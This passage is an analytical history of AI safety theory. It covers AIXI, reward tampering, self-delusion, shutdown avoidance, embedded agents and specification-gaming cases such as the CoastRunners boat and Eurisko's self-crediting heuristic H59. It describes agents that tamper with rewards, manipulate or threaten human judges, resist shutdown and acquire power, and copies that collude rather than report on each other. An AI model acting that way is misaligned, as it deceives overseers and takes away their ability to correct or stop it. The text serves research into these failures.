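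The usual definition of success in this theory doesn't penalize an agent for falling into a trap, because it compares the agent with the best that any agent could do *from its present position*. A permanently broken robot can do no better than 0, so it passes by scoring 0. If AIQI made 1% of its choices at random, it would press the button by accident about once in 200 steps, and the proof of its near-optimality would still hold. An agent in a world with traps has to risk ruin if it explores, or remaining ignorant if it doesn't. AIXI has the second problem, since it may explore too little. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof that no deterministic agent, AIXI included, can guarantee that it will eventually come within a margin smaller than one quarter of the best return in every environment.

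Experimenters usually restart a gridworld after a failure, which has the same effect as a reliable repair service. Nothing there is permanent, so it matters little if an agent loses its body or its owner loses control of it. For the owner, tampering can also be a trap, because an agent that guards its reward process prevents the owner from ever correcting it again. None of this analysis requires unlimited computation. The table uses only arithmetic, and the Alberta Plan's agents, which live one continuous life, could encounter traps as easily as AIXI could.

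### An agent outside its own world

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Rob, a critic, and Xia, an invented defender. Rob shares Orseau's complaint that AIXI is separate from its environment and can't represent a change to its own mind. He thinks this is a worse fault than being uncomputable, and the computable version, AIXI*tl*, has it too.

Xia suggests training a robot that runs AIXI to fear anvils and cliffs by punishing it whenever it goes near one. Rob answers that the robot would learn what its programmers consider deadly, which may differ from what is actually deadly. It might also notice that a hand moves toward a button before each punishment, and infer that it wouldn't be punished without the hand. Training meant to make up for the robot's ignorance of its own body would then give it a motive to tamper with the punishment.

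Xia also suggests including programs that halt, so that AIXI can represent its experience ending. Rob replies that a program with a special ending is longer than one that simply continues, so AIXI will favor the one that continues. Martin and colleagues' analysis of missing probability partly supports both positions. AIXI's mathematics can represent death, but the longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of the chance of dying falls toward zero.

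The formula had room for the agent's death long before anyone gave it much attention. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used the same incomplete probabilities and mentioned death as one possible interpretation, but they added that nothing depended on the interpretation and called the device "primarily a technical trick". Hutter had introduced AIXI fifteen years earlier, and it was another year before he, Martin and Everitt made death the subject of a paper, so working with the formula evidently didn't require him to treat mortality as an important topic.

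For self-delusion, Ring and Orseau added the delusion box by hand but left AIXI itself unchanged, whereas self-modification required a new kind of agent. AIXI's separation from its environment is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that limit analysis exposed self-modification and shutdown avoidance than to the claim that it exposed self-delusion.

An agent must be able to reach its camera to tamper with it, but it doesn't need unlimited computation. The cleaning robot whose model included a covered camera still covered it with limited computation, while even an optimal planner can't tamper with a camera it has no way to reach.

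Ring and Orseau used optimal planning for a narrower purpose, to rule out weak planning as the cause of an agent's failure. Considering every computable environment also guards against omissions. A designer who lists a robot's states by hand may overlook the one in which its camera is covered, whereas AIXI's hypotheses include worlds with reachable cameras whether or not anyone has thought of them. But a theorist still has to choose which of those worlds to analyze. Ring and Orseau chose one with a delusion box, and the agent's optimality then largely determined what it would do there.

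Treating the agent as part of its world can even overturn the theory's initial ranking of agents. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report a 2012 result by Orseau and Ring that, if the environment can alter an agent's memory, the simplest random agent sometimes outperforms the most intelligent deterministic one. For example, a game might erase the agent's memory after every round and reward it only when its choice of left or right differs from its previous choice. A deterministic agent faces the same situation each round, so it always makes the same choice and never wins, while an agent that tosses a coin wins half the time.

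### Optimal by whose prior?

AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, but a program's length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the language the program is written in. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. It sees only the consequences of its own actions, so a bad initial belief can keep it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that belief.

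Their most striking example is the "dogmatic prior". Take any computable policy π, such as sitting in a corner. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments AIXI considers. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. The dogmatic prior combines them:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

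While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their shares of its belief stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. A deviation earns no reward under ν and at most 1 per step under ξ, so the agent values it at less than ε.

With ε = 0.01, a robot that expects a reward of 0.05 per step in its corner values every alternative at less than 0.01. Even if cleaning would actually yield 0.9, the robot stays in the corner, because staying is optimal according to its beliefs.

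The policy could also be to clean and never touch the camera. An AIXI with that prior would leave its camera alone as long as it expected more than ε reward from honest cleaning, however much reward tampering would actually bring. Cohen and Hutter exclude such agents by assuming that the agent has no overwhelming bias toward the intended goal. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that without this assumption, unlimited computation and perfect planning are compatible with almost any behavior.

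Leike and Hutter also undermine other older claims for AIXI's optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one of them. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy, because for each one there are environments that reward it and punish its rivals. On Shane Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, a policy of doing nothing can get almost the highest possible score if the universal Turing machine used in the measure is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though they think it may still serve as a gold standard.

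A defender of AIXI can fairly reply that nobody would choose such priors. Leike and Hutter themselves describe a machine that makes an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent between all actions, and they call it unnatural because its shortest program is longer than that lifetime. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Their suggested remedy, extra exploration, leads back to the problem of traps. The dogmatic prior works only because the threatened punishment is permanent. If the punishment lasted ten steps, the agent could test the threat once, at little risk, and learn that it was false.

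### Attempts to put the agent back

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but never suspects that the game is simulating him. The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to check that assumption.

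In about the simplest environment possible, the reward always equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. Even there, for some sequences of actions, the repaired agent, called joint AIXI, provably never learns to predict the next reward reliably. An adversary has to pick such a sequence, and no program can generate it. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by its own choices, so the proof doesn't show that the agent would fail in practice.

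Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 largely solves the problem, because the agent then learns every deterministic computable environment that keeps running. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open question. Rescaling has a drawback for analyzing shutdown, though, because it removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the chance of death.

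Other repairs use a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. The oracle lets an agent include others like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but the agent still has unlimited computation, and they find it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. A 2012 model by Orseau and Ring goes to the other extreme, treating the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The model seems to capture every problem of embedding, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

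*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with agents that predict their own actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even if that universe is not ergodic. Because the agent also predicts its own choices, it can treat them as evidence about what similar agents will do.

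The effect is clearest when two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 3*p* for cooperating and 5 − 4*p* for defecting. An agent that reasons this way therefore cooperates once *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Ordinary AIXI treats its own action as coming from outside the world, so it has no such reason to cooperate. Cooperation between copies is welcome when they are negotiating, but less desirable when an operator has asked one to report on the other.

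None of this work removes the incentive to tamper. If anything, an agent that understood its sensors and code as physical objects would be better at finding ways to change them.

### A world bigger than any agent

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed start from the agent's limits. Their big world hypothesis, as Amii (2023) summarized it from a talk by Javed, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy.

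An agent with limited memory, then, often does best if it keeps learning. Suppose a robot can store only one number, its estimate of how dusty the floor is. It alternates between 1,000 steps in a kitchen with a dust level of 0.2 and 1,000 steps in a hall with a level of 0.8. The best fixed estimate is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.09 at every step. A robot that moves its estimate halfway toward each new reading makes large errors only just after it changes rooms, and its squared error averages about 0.0005. With room for two numbers and a way to tell the rooms apart, it could stop learning and be right in both, so the advantage of continual learning comes from the shortage of memory.

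Researchers have begun to develop a theory of agents with limited capacity. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) suggests that agents should minimize their average error over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on capacity. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, derives the limit from the agent being embedded in its environment, rather than imposing it from outside. The agent is a finite region of a larger computation that can run any program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on itself and its eight neighbors. However large the region, the rest of the grid is larger, so the agent always has less capacity than its environment. The paper contrasts this with AIXI, where agent and environment are both unbounded.

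Their agent pursues what they call interactivity instead of reward. Its behavior is interactive if it is hard to predict without learning but becomes predictable with it. A constant stream of zeros and pure noise both score nothing, since the first leaves nothing to learn and the second can't be learned. In practice, they measure how much lower an agent's prediction errors are than those of an agent that has stopped learning, so any agent that stops is suboptimal by construction. In their tests, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, while deep nonlinear networks, the kind that most AI systems use, struggled to sustain it.

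One of the idealized settings that Lewandowski and colleagues use closely resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the agent writes its own inputs and so "exerts full control over its experience". Ring and Orseau built the delusion box to expose a failure, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues use their setting to study learning. They would count an agent that kept inventing patterns for itself to learn as a success, since their measure doesn't require the patterns to come from the outside world. That is harmless in a study of learning algorithms, but the same agent in charge of a house would have no reason to observe the house. Researchers studying limited capacity can evidently arrive at an agent that controls its own inputs without having reason to see it as a danger.

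### Risks that depend on limited computation

The theory of AIXI leaves out some risks because it assumes unlimited computation, which gives AIXI no reason to seek a faster computer. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) describes agents that control how often they make decisions in order to use computation efficiently. It also notes that a long-lived agent may gain access to more and cheaper computing power during its life. But an agent that earns more reward by thinking longer has a reason to acquire computing power and to object when someone takes it away.

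An agent that never finishes learning also has no final policy to approve. Its owner might test it thoroughly in March and find that it behaves differently by June, especially if its capacity is so small that new lessons displace old ones. This problem is now practical as well as theoretical, since Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

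An agent that can't behave optimally may still be able to tamper, because tampering can be much simpler than the task it replaces. A robot may lack the capacity to clean a changing house well and still be easily capable of leaving a towel over a camera. The big world hypothesis can also make tampering look more remote than it is, since theorems about optimal agents may seem to describe nothing real if no agent will ever behave optimally.

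Limited capacity can strengthen the incentive to tamper. Suppose a perfect cleaner would earn 0.9 per step and a small robot earns only 0.4. For an optimal planner, that difference would lower Ring and Orseau's threshold for using a delusion box from about 91% to about 63%. The small robot isn't an optimal planner, so the exact figures don't apply to it, but it still has more to gain from tampering than a perfect cleaner would. However, it is less likely to work out in advance that tampering is possible, and may have to discover this by chance.

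A small agent can't carry out a plan with many steps, such as behaving well until its owner stops checking and then covering the camera. A researcher who works only with small agents will not see that behavior, and the big world hypothesis gives no reason to calculate when it would start to benefit an agent.

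## The written record of who described these failures, and when

Someone could have foreseen reward tampering without studying AIXI, since simple arithmetic shows that a reward-seeking robot may do best by covering its camera. Written texts can show whether anyone did. Hutter first described AIXI in 2000, so any earlier account of reward tampering, self-delusion or shutdown avoidance can't have come from analyzing it. Later accounts may still have come from other sources.

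### Rats and wishes

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. Rats with the electrode in certain places pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, traces the word "wirehead" to experiments like this. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, described wireheading in a 2013 survey as already well known in neuroscience.

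The rats were bounded agents. They learned to use the lever by trial and error, and they didn't have to work out how to reach their own reward circuits, because the experimenters had connected the lever to those circuits. A simple Q-learning agent with a reachable reward switch on its floor would be in much the same position. So nearly fifty years before AIXI, there was good evidence that an ordinary learner will take control of its reward when the means are within reach, but no evidence that it would go looking for the means, as a planner such as AIXI might.

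Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he illustrated the danger by retelling "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

The monkey's paw grants what the couple asked for, even if that isn't what they meant. Reward gaming works the same way and requires no great intelligence, since a simple machine can follow a bad instruction. Wiener also feared that people would be too slow to stop the machine, but he didn't describe a machine that resists being stopped.

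### Hutter's remark about teachers

Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), closes with a discussion that covers game theory, non-computable physics and consciousness, but not an agent interfering with its rewards. Hutter raised that subject in a later introduction to the theory, in a passage about robots with bodies.

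In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that a broken robot earns less reward, so a robot that maximizes reward will also maintain itself. But it may have no time to learn how, because it can work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive, as animals do.

Hutter then considered agents that get their rewards from people. Sufficiently intelligent ones may get more reward by psychologically manipulating their human teachers, or by threatening them. If there is nobody to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought it would probably resist this, for the same reason most people don't take hard drugs.

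Hutter's comparison of reward hacking with drugs assumes that hacking shortens the agent's life. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work and 1 per step for hacking. Over 10,000 steps, honest work gives it a total of 6,000. If it hacks but neglects its battery and stops after 500 steps, it gets only 500. But if it hacks and still takes the time to recharge, it gets nearly 10,000. Hutter gives no reason why it would neglect its battery.

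Human judges are part of the reward process, so an agent that manipulates or threatens them to get more reward is tampering with that process. Hutter, who invented AIXI, described this failure early. He called it a general sociological problem that "has nothing specifically to do with AIXI", because anything more intelligent than people can manipulate them. This counts against the claim that analyzing optimal agents forced researchers to notice tampering. Hutter had some motive to deny that the problem depended on his theory, since it would otherwise look like a fault in his own model. But he reached the subject by giving the agent a body and human teachers, and he doesn't mention unlimited computation in his reasoning.

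Hutter's passage on manipulating and threatening people was in print by 2005 and may go back to 2003. The title page of his paper is dated 17 January 2003, but the bibliography includes works from 2004, so he must have revised the text later. The published version, Hutter (2007), is a chapter in a Springer volume. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, cites the passage from Hutter's book, which he dates to 2005.

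Hibbard proposed in 2001 that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use it as a reward. In his 2014 book he acknowledges that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness. One of his illustrations shows an agent that performs brain surgery on a user, who then rewards it whether or not it helps.

### AIXI as a test case on the mailing lists

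Hutter's web page for *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) links to discussions of the theory from 2002 and 2003 on the AGI mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took part in the list's arguments about AIXI and complained that people defended their own designs by promising to add features. When he told Hibbard that reinforcement alone wouldn't make an AI safe, Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had overlooked temporal credit assignment, the part of a learning system that identifies which earlier actions led to a reward.

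Yudkowsky argued that nobody could defend AIXI in this way because it has a complete mathematical definition. He offered to show Ben Goertzel, another AI developer, that Goertzel's plan for teaching an AI morality would wipe out humanity if someone tried it on AIXI.

Yudkowsky (2005) described the case about reward in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. He asked how anyone could prove that an AI would remain friendly to people while it rewrote itself. He wanted an invariant, a property that provably survives every rewrite, and he used AIXI to show how an invariant could fail.

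Suppose someone builds a self-improving version of AIXI that provably always maximizes its "reward channel", which at first is a big green button attached to the machine. The AI might then redefine the term to mean an internal counter it can easily increase. The proof would still hold, but it would be useless. Yudkowsky thought that if everything instead worked exactly as Hutter specified, AIXI would reorganize everything within its reach to keep the channel at its maximum, without regard for human lives.

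Both cases are reward tampering, and the second also implies shutdown avoidance, because anyone who could switch the machine off would threaten its reward. Only the second relies on AIXI as Hutter defined it, since the first needs an agent that can rewrite itself, which the original theory doesn't describe. Yudkowsky describes each case in a sentence or two, without a derivation.

These messages are better evidence for the power of limit analysis than Hutter's remark is, but Yudkowsky was already worried before he examined AIXI. He told the mailing list that his conclusions came from a large body of unpublished theory about AI morality, and that he had checked AIXI's definition against what he already believed. AIXI was more useful to him for persuading others than for discovering the danger, because his opponents couldn't redefine it halfway through an argument.

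### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) contains the best-known early argument that an AI would try to avoid being shut down. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own standard being off is one of the worst things that can happen. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to resist, even if it has no survival instinct or dislike of people. Omohundro concluded that it would resist shutdown unless its designers took special care.

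He derived other drives by the same reasoning. The robot has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, because they would let it play better chess, and to copy itself, because the copy would play chess too. It also has a reason to protect its goal, an argument that Everitt and colleagues later formalized.

Omohundro drew on the economic theory of rational choice, not AIXI. His robot must have a stable goal and some ability to plan, but it need not be optimal. Only a bounded agent would have the drive to acquire computers. The argument also depends on how the robot rates being off. Martin and colleagues later showed that an AIXI agent would prefer to be off if its rewards were always negative.

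Omohundro and Yudkowsky disagreed about tampering. Omohundro expected rational systems to protect themselves against "counterfeit utility", meaning a high score that no longer reflects success. A chess robot whose goal is to win real games can predict that reprogramming its win counter would lead it to win fewer of them. He knew that a badly designed system could still fail in this way, and cited Eurisko, an early program in which one rule had learned to get credit for other rules' work.

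Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons this way, but this reasoning offers no protection if the robot's goal is the number on the counter. In his 2013 survey, Yampolskiy reported that many people believed rational machines would choose not to wirehead. He disagreed, and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity.

### From optimal agents to cleaning robots

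Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* and Ring and Orseau's delusion-box paper, both from 2011, rely on optimal agents. Hutter and Yudkowsky had each described tampering earlier, in a few sentences. Ring and Orseau stated conditions under which it would happen and extended the problem to agents that don't seek reward.

Five years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented the same failures to researchers who trained neural networks. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their co-authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. It might disable its vision so that it finds none, which is self-delusion, or cover a mess with something opaque. They also explained that a real reward comes from a physical device, and that an agent able to act broadly enough on the world could tamper with it.

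"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and his co-authors, describes failures that don't require an optimal agent. It draws on failures in real programs, but it also cites Ring and Orseau, Dewey and other theorists. These citations are better evidence of influence than the order of publication dates, because they show that the theory had reached people outside the AIXI tradition. They don't show that those people would have missed the problem without it.

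Hutter's position changed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he asked whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers, one of a series of questions that were mostly still open. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviewed the arguments that agents such as AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to control their own reward. It also presented a variant that learns not to do so. The variant relies on a human mentor less and less often, and learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor.

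*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the argument to trained reinforcement learning agents, using an analogy with a grizzly bear instead of mathematics. The bear may perform for a person who gives it fish, but once it understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to keep performing. An AI that understood where its reward came from could tamper with the source to get the maximum at every step, even if it had found no way to do what people asked. People might notice and intervene, so it would first try to preserve itself and gain enough control to tamper safely. The agent in this argument understands the world well but has limited computation.

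### Two editions of the textbook

The first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook came out in 1998, two years before Hutter's report. It already contains the warning about the chess program and the rule that puts the reward outside the agent, so that the agent can't decree that it has received a reward.

An agent that awards itself reward is tampering in the plainest sense. Sutton and Barto considered this before AIXI existed, but they didn't ask whether a capable machine might get past the boundary they had drawn. Their book ends with case studies, such as a backgammon program and elevator control, and has no section on safety.

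In the last chapter of the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), Sutton and Barto list making it acceptably safe to put learning agents into physical environments as one of the most pressing areas for research. In Section 17.4, on designing reward signals, they warn that agents can find unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward, some of them dangerous, and call this a "longstanding and critical challenge".

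In Section 17.6, on the future of artificial intelligence, Sutton and Barto return to the problem, citing Wiener's account of the monkey's paw and Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. They also refer readers to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. They add that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has probably seen a system find surprising ways to get a lot of reward. Some are good new solutions, but others violate requirements the designer never thought to state.

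Researchers in the textbook tradition wrote about reward gaming and considered it common, so any version of the explanation in which they never saw rewards go wrong is false.

Tampering is harder to find in the second edition. The phrase "unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward" is broad enough to include it, but all the examples are of machines that do what someone asked and cause harm. The broom, for example, doesn't interfere with the apprentice's judgment of its work. In section 17.4, Sutton and Barto come close to describing self-delusion when they write that reward signals may depend on things inside a larger system, including memories, ideas "or even hallucinations". They see this mainly as an opportunity, because it could allow an agent to learn to control the cognitive architecture it belongs to.

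These sections also don't discuss agents that try to avoid shutdown or otherwise prevent intervention. Sutton and Barto write that careful reward design is essential when an agent acts without people to vet its actions or an easy way to interrupt it. Like Wiener, they are concerned that people may lack a way to intervene.

Lack of contact between the two traditions doesn't easily explain these omissions. The notes to the same chapter credit Mark Ring with an influential unpublished thought experiment about predictions. Ring had co-written the delusion-box paper seven years earlier, but neither section mentions the box.

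Sutton and Barto argue that the hazards of reinforcement learning are not completely different from those that engineers have managed in other uses of optimization and control, and they recommend adapting methods from control engineering. This advice is sensible for gaming and for accidents during learning, but less helpful for tampering. An ordinary thermostat doesn't plan ways to manipulate its own sensor, so the usual methods for checking thermostats don't have to guard against that.

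### Priority and influence

| Date | Text | Failure described | Does the argument need an optimal agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1954 | Olds and Milner | Direct control of reward, which the experimenters made possible | No |
| 1960–64 | Wiener | Gaming | No |
| 1998 | Sutton and Barto, first edition | Gaming; self-awarded reward, which they exclude by definition | No |
| 2003–05 | Hutter | Tampering through human teachers; direct tampering, which he doubts | No |
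| 2005 | Yudkowsky | Tampering | In one of two cases |
| 2008 | Omohundro | Shutdown avoidance | No |
| 2011 | Dewey; Ring and Orseau | Tampering; also self-delusion and survival in Ring and Orseau | Yes |
| 2016 | Amodei and co-authors | Gaming, tampering, self-delusion | No |
| 2018 | Sutton and Barto, second edition | Gaming | No |

People had described direct control of reward before AIXI existed, and Hutter and Yudkowsky both discussed tampering before anyone in the AIXI tradition had derived it, so "forced" is too strong for what limit analysis did in the case of tampering. Omohundro's argument about shutdown avoidance came three years before Ring and Orseau's work on survival and drew on a different body of theory.

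The AIXI tradition added precision by fully defining an agent, so nobody could explain away its failures by promising another feature. It also produced some results that would have been hard to guess, such as the conditions under which a reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves like a survival agent. The claim that limit analysis exposed failures is strongest for these results.

The dates show little more than when someone wrote an idea down, and the idea may have had no effect on anyone's research. Hutter's remark was in print for about six years before Ring and Orseau published their model. Sutton and Barto cited Wiener's warning in 2018, but that doesn't mean the warning had guided the experiments of the previous fifty years. The choice of texts also depends on hindsight, since people search old books for sentences that resemble a problem they already know. A problem's absence from a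 textbook is only weak evidence that its authors overlooked it, because they may have discussed it often elsewhere.

The order of the surviving texts can also differ from the order in which people first made the arguments. One person later recalled arguing to Hutter in 2002 that AIXI would wirehead, and getting no reply. That would place the argument before Hutter's own remark. Yudkowsky wrote years afterward that, after talking to people at the Singularity Institute, Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying so and called these mainly open questions. Yudkowsky stood by his recollection but conceded that he might have misremembered.

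## Chance findings in small learning systems

Researchers have reported accidents in small experiments since the early 1980s, and these reports support Sutton and Barto's view that reward gaming is common. They contain very little reward tampering and almost nothing like shutdown avoidance. The two clearest cases of tampering came from programs that searched for better programs or rules and had access to whatever determined the score. Neither case involved reinforcement learning.

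### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that acts at random almost never gets there, so they gave it small extra rewards for partial progress, a method called shaping. The agent learned to ride in circles. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such failures, it earned reward for getting closer to the goal but lost none for moving away.

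Suppose the shaping reward is 1 for each meter gained, and each lap takes the bicycle 10 meters closer and then 10 meters farther away. Every lap earns 10, and the agent can ride as many laps as it likes. If each meter lost also costs 1, the reward at each step is the change in the distance $d$ to the goal, and the total over $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[d(s_t)-d(s_{t+1})\big] = d(s_0)-d(s_n)$$

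A lap that ends where it began then earns no reward. Andrew Ng and two co-authors published a general version of this remedy in 1999. They also mentioned a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible.

These researchers were trying to make learning faster, and a bad shaping reward was an obstacle they could remove. Randløv and Alstrøm's abstract presents the bicycle problem as solved and does not mention the circles.

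OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

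The boat circled for much the same reason as the bicycle, but Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the OpenAI post, interpreted it very differently, as a sign of the general problem that designers often can't express exactly what they want and reward something easier to measure instead. They suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people for feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. The boat's behavior surprised the researchers, but Amodei had co-written a paper on such failures earlier that year, so they already had a theory of why it mattered.

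The boat later became a standard example in more formal work. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* opens with it and proves that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is safe from gaming only if one of them is constant. Laidlaw (2025) began the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the same boat.

### Surprises in digital evolution

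Many other cases come from digital evolution, a kind of search modeled on breeding. A computer scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. The search doesn't plan ahead. The fitness function plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning, and a designer can choose it just as badly.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people in the field. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, scoring each by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly made them fast. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

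Three years later Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot. Another team's search found an unknown bug in the Atari game Q\*bert and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

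Feldt's case is close to tampering, because the measurement failed. But his software could control only the braking pressure, so it exploited a fault in the measuring code without changing the code. His experience led to early work on using evolution to find bugs in software.

Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably the gap between what experimenters mean to select and what they do select. Yet most stories of such surprises had never appeared in print. A researcher who finds this kind of fault usually fixes it, runs the experiment again, and tells the story only as a joke at conferences. The organizers of a "greatest hits" collection asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32. Failures of this kind were therefore more common than the published record suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

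### The specification gaming list

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna maintained a longer public list. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presented it on DeepMind's website. A later copy, posted online as *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries dated from 1983 to 2023. The first column of numbers below follows the labels in that copy. The other two come from classifying the entries as gaming or tampering based on their short descriptions, which sometimes takes judgment.

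| Kind of system | Entries | Clear tampering | Borderline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary or genetic search | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Learning from a model of human ratings | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Language models | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 2 | 3 |

The two clear cases are Eurisko and a program that deleted the file used to check it. Eurisko is listed as a genetic algorithm, although it worked by applying rules of thumb.

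One borderline case is a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object while people judged its attempts through a camera. According to the DeepMind post, the hand learned to fool them by hovering between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to have a grip. This misled the judges, who were part of the reward process, but didn't alter them or the camera. The hand also didn't need to know that anyone was watching. Once a movement had happened to look like a grasp, the judges' approval was enough to reinforce it.

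In another case, a robot kept a contact sensor active when nothing was touching it. In the third case, an agent practiced a video game inside its own learned model of the game. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the agent found movements that stopped the imaginary monsters from ever shooting fireballs. This resembles self-delusion because the agent controlled what it would experience next. But it did so by exploiting errors in the model, so the same movements would presumably not protect it in the real game.

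The list cannot show how often any failure occurs, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. It also overrepresents amusing stories, and contributors were asked for examples of gaming. The shortage of tampering cases is still informative. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, had worked with Hutter on the theory of optimal agents. They would have recognized tampering in a reinforcement learning experiment and had good reason to publicize it.

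### Eurisko's credit for discoveries

Eurisko was a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, game strategy and chip design, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its own search. Lenat, then at Stanford, described it in *EURISKO* (1983). Each heuristic had a numerical worth of up to about 1,000. The program also recorded who or what created each concept. The journalist George Johnson reported that at first this was always Lenat, but that the names of heuristics gradually replaced his.

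One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat's team examined it with some excitement but couldn't see what it was doing so well. They monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 counts as tampering because it falsified the records Eurisko used to judge its heuristics. Eurisko produced many heuristics by altering old ones, and one that happened to credit itself with others' work would look valuable and survive, even if it did not understand the records or plan to deceive anyone.

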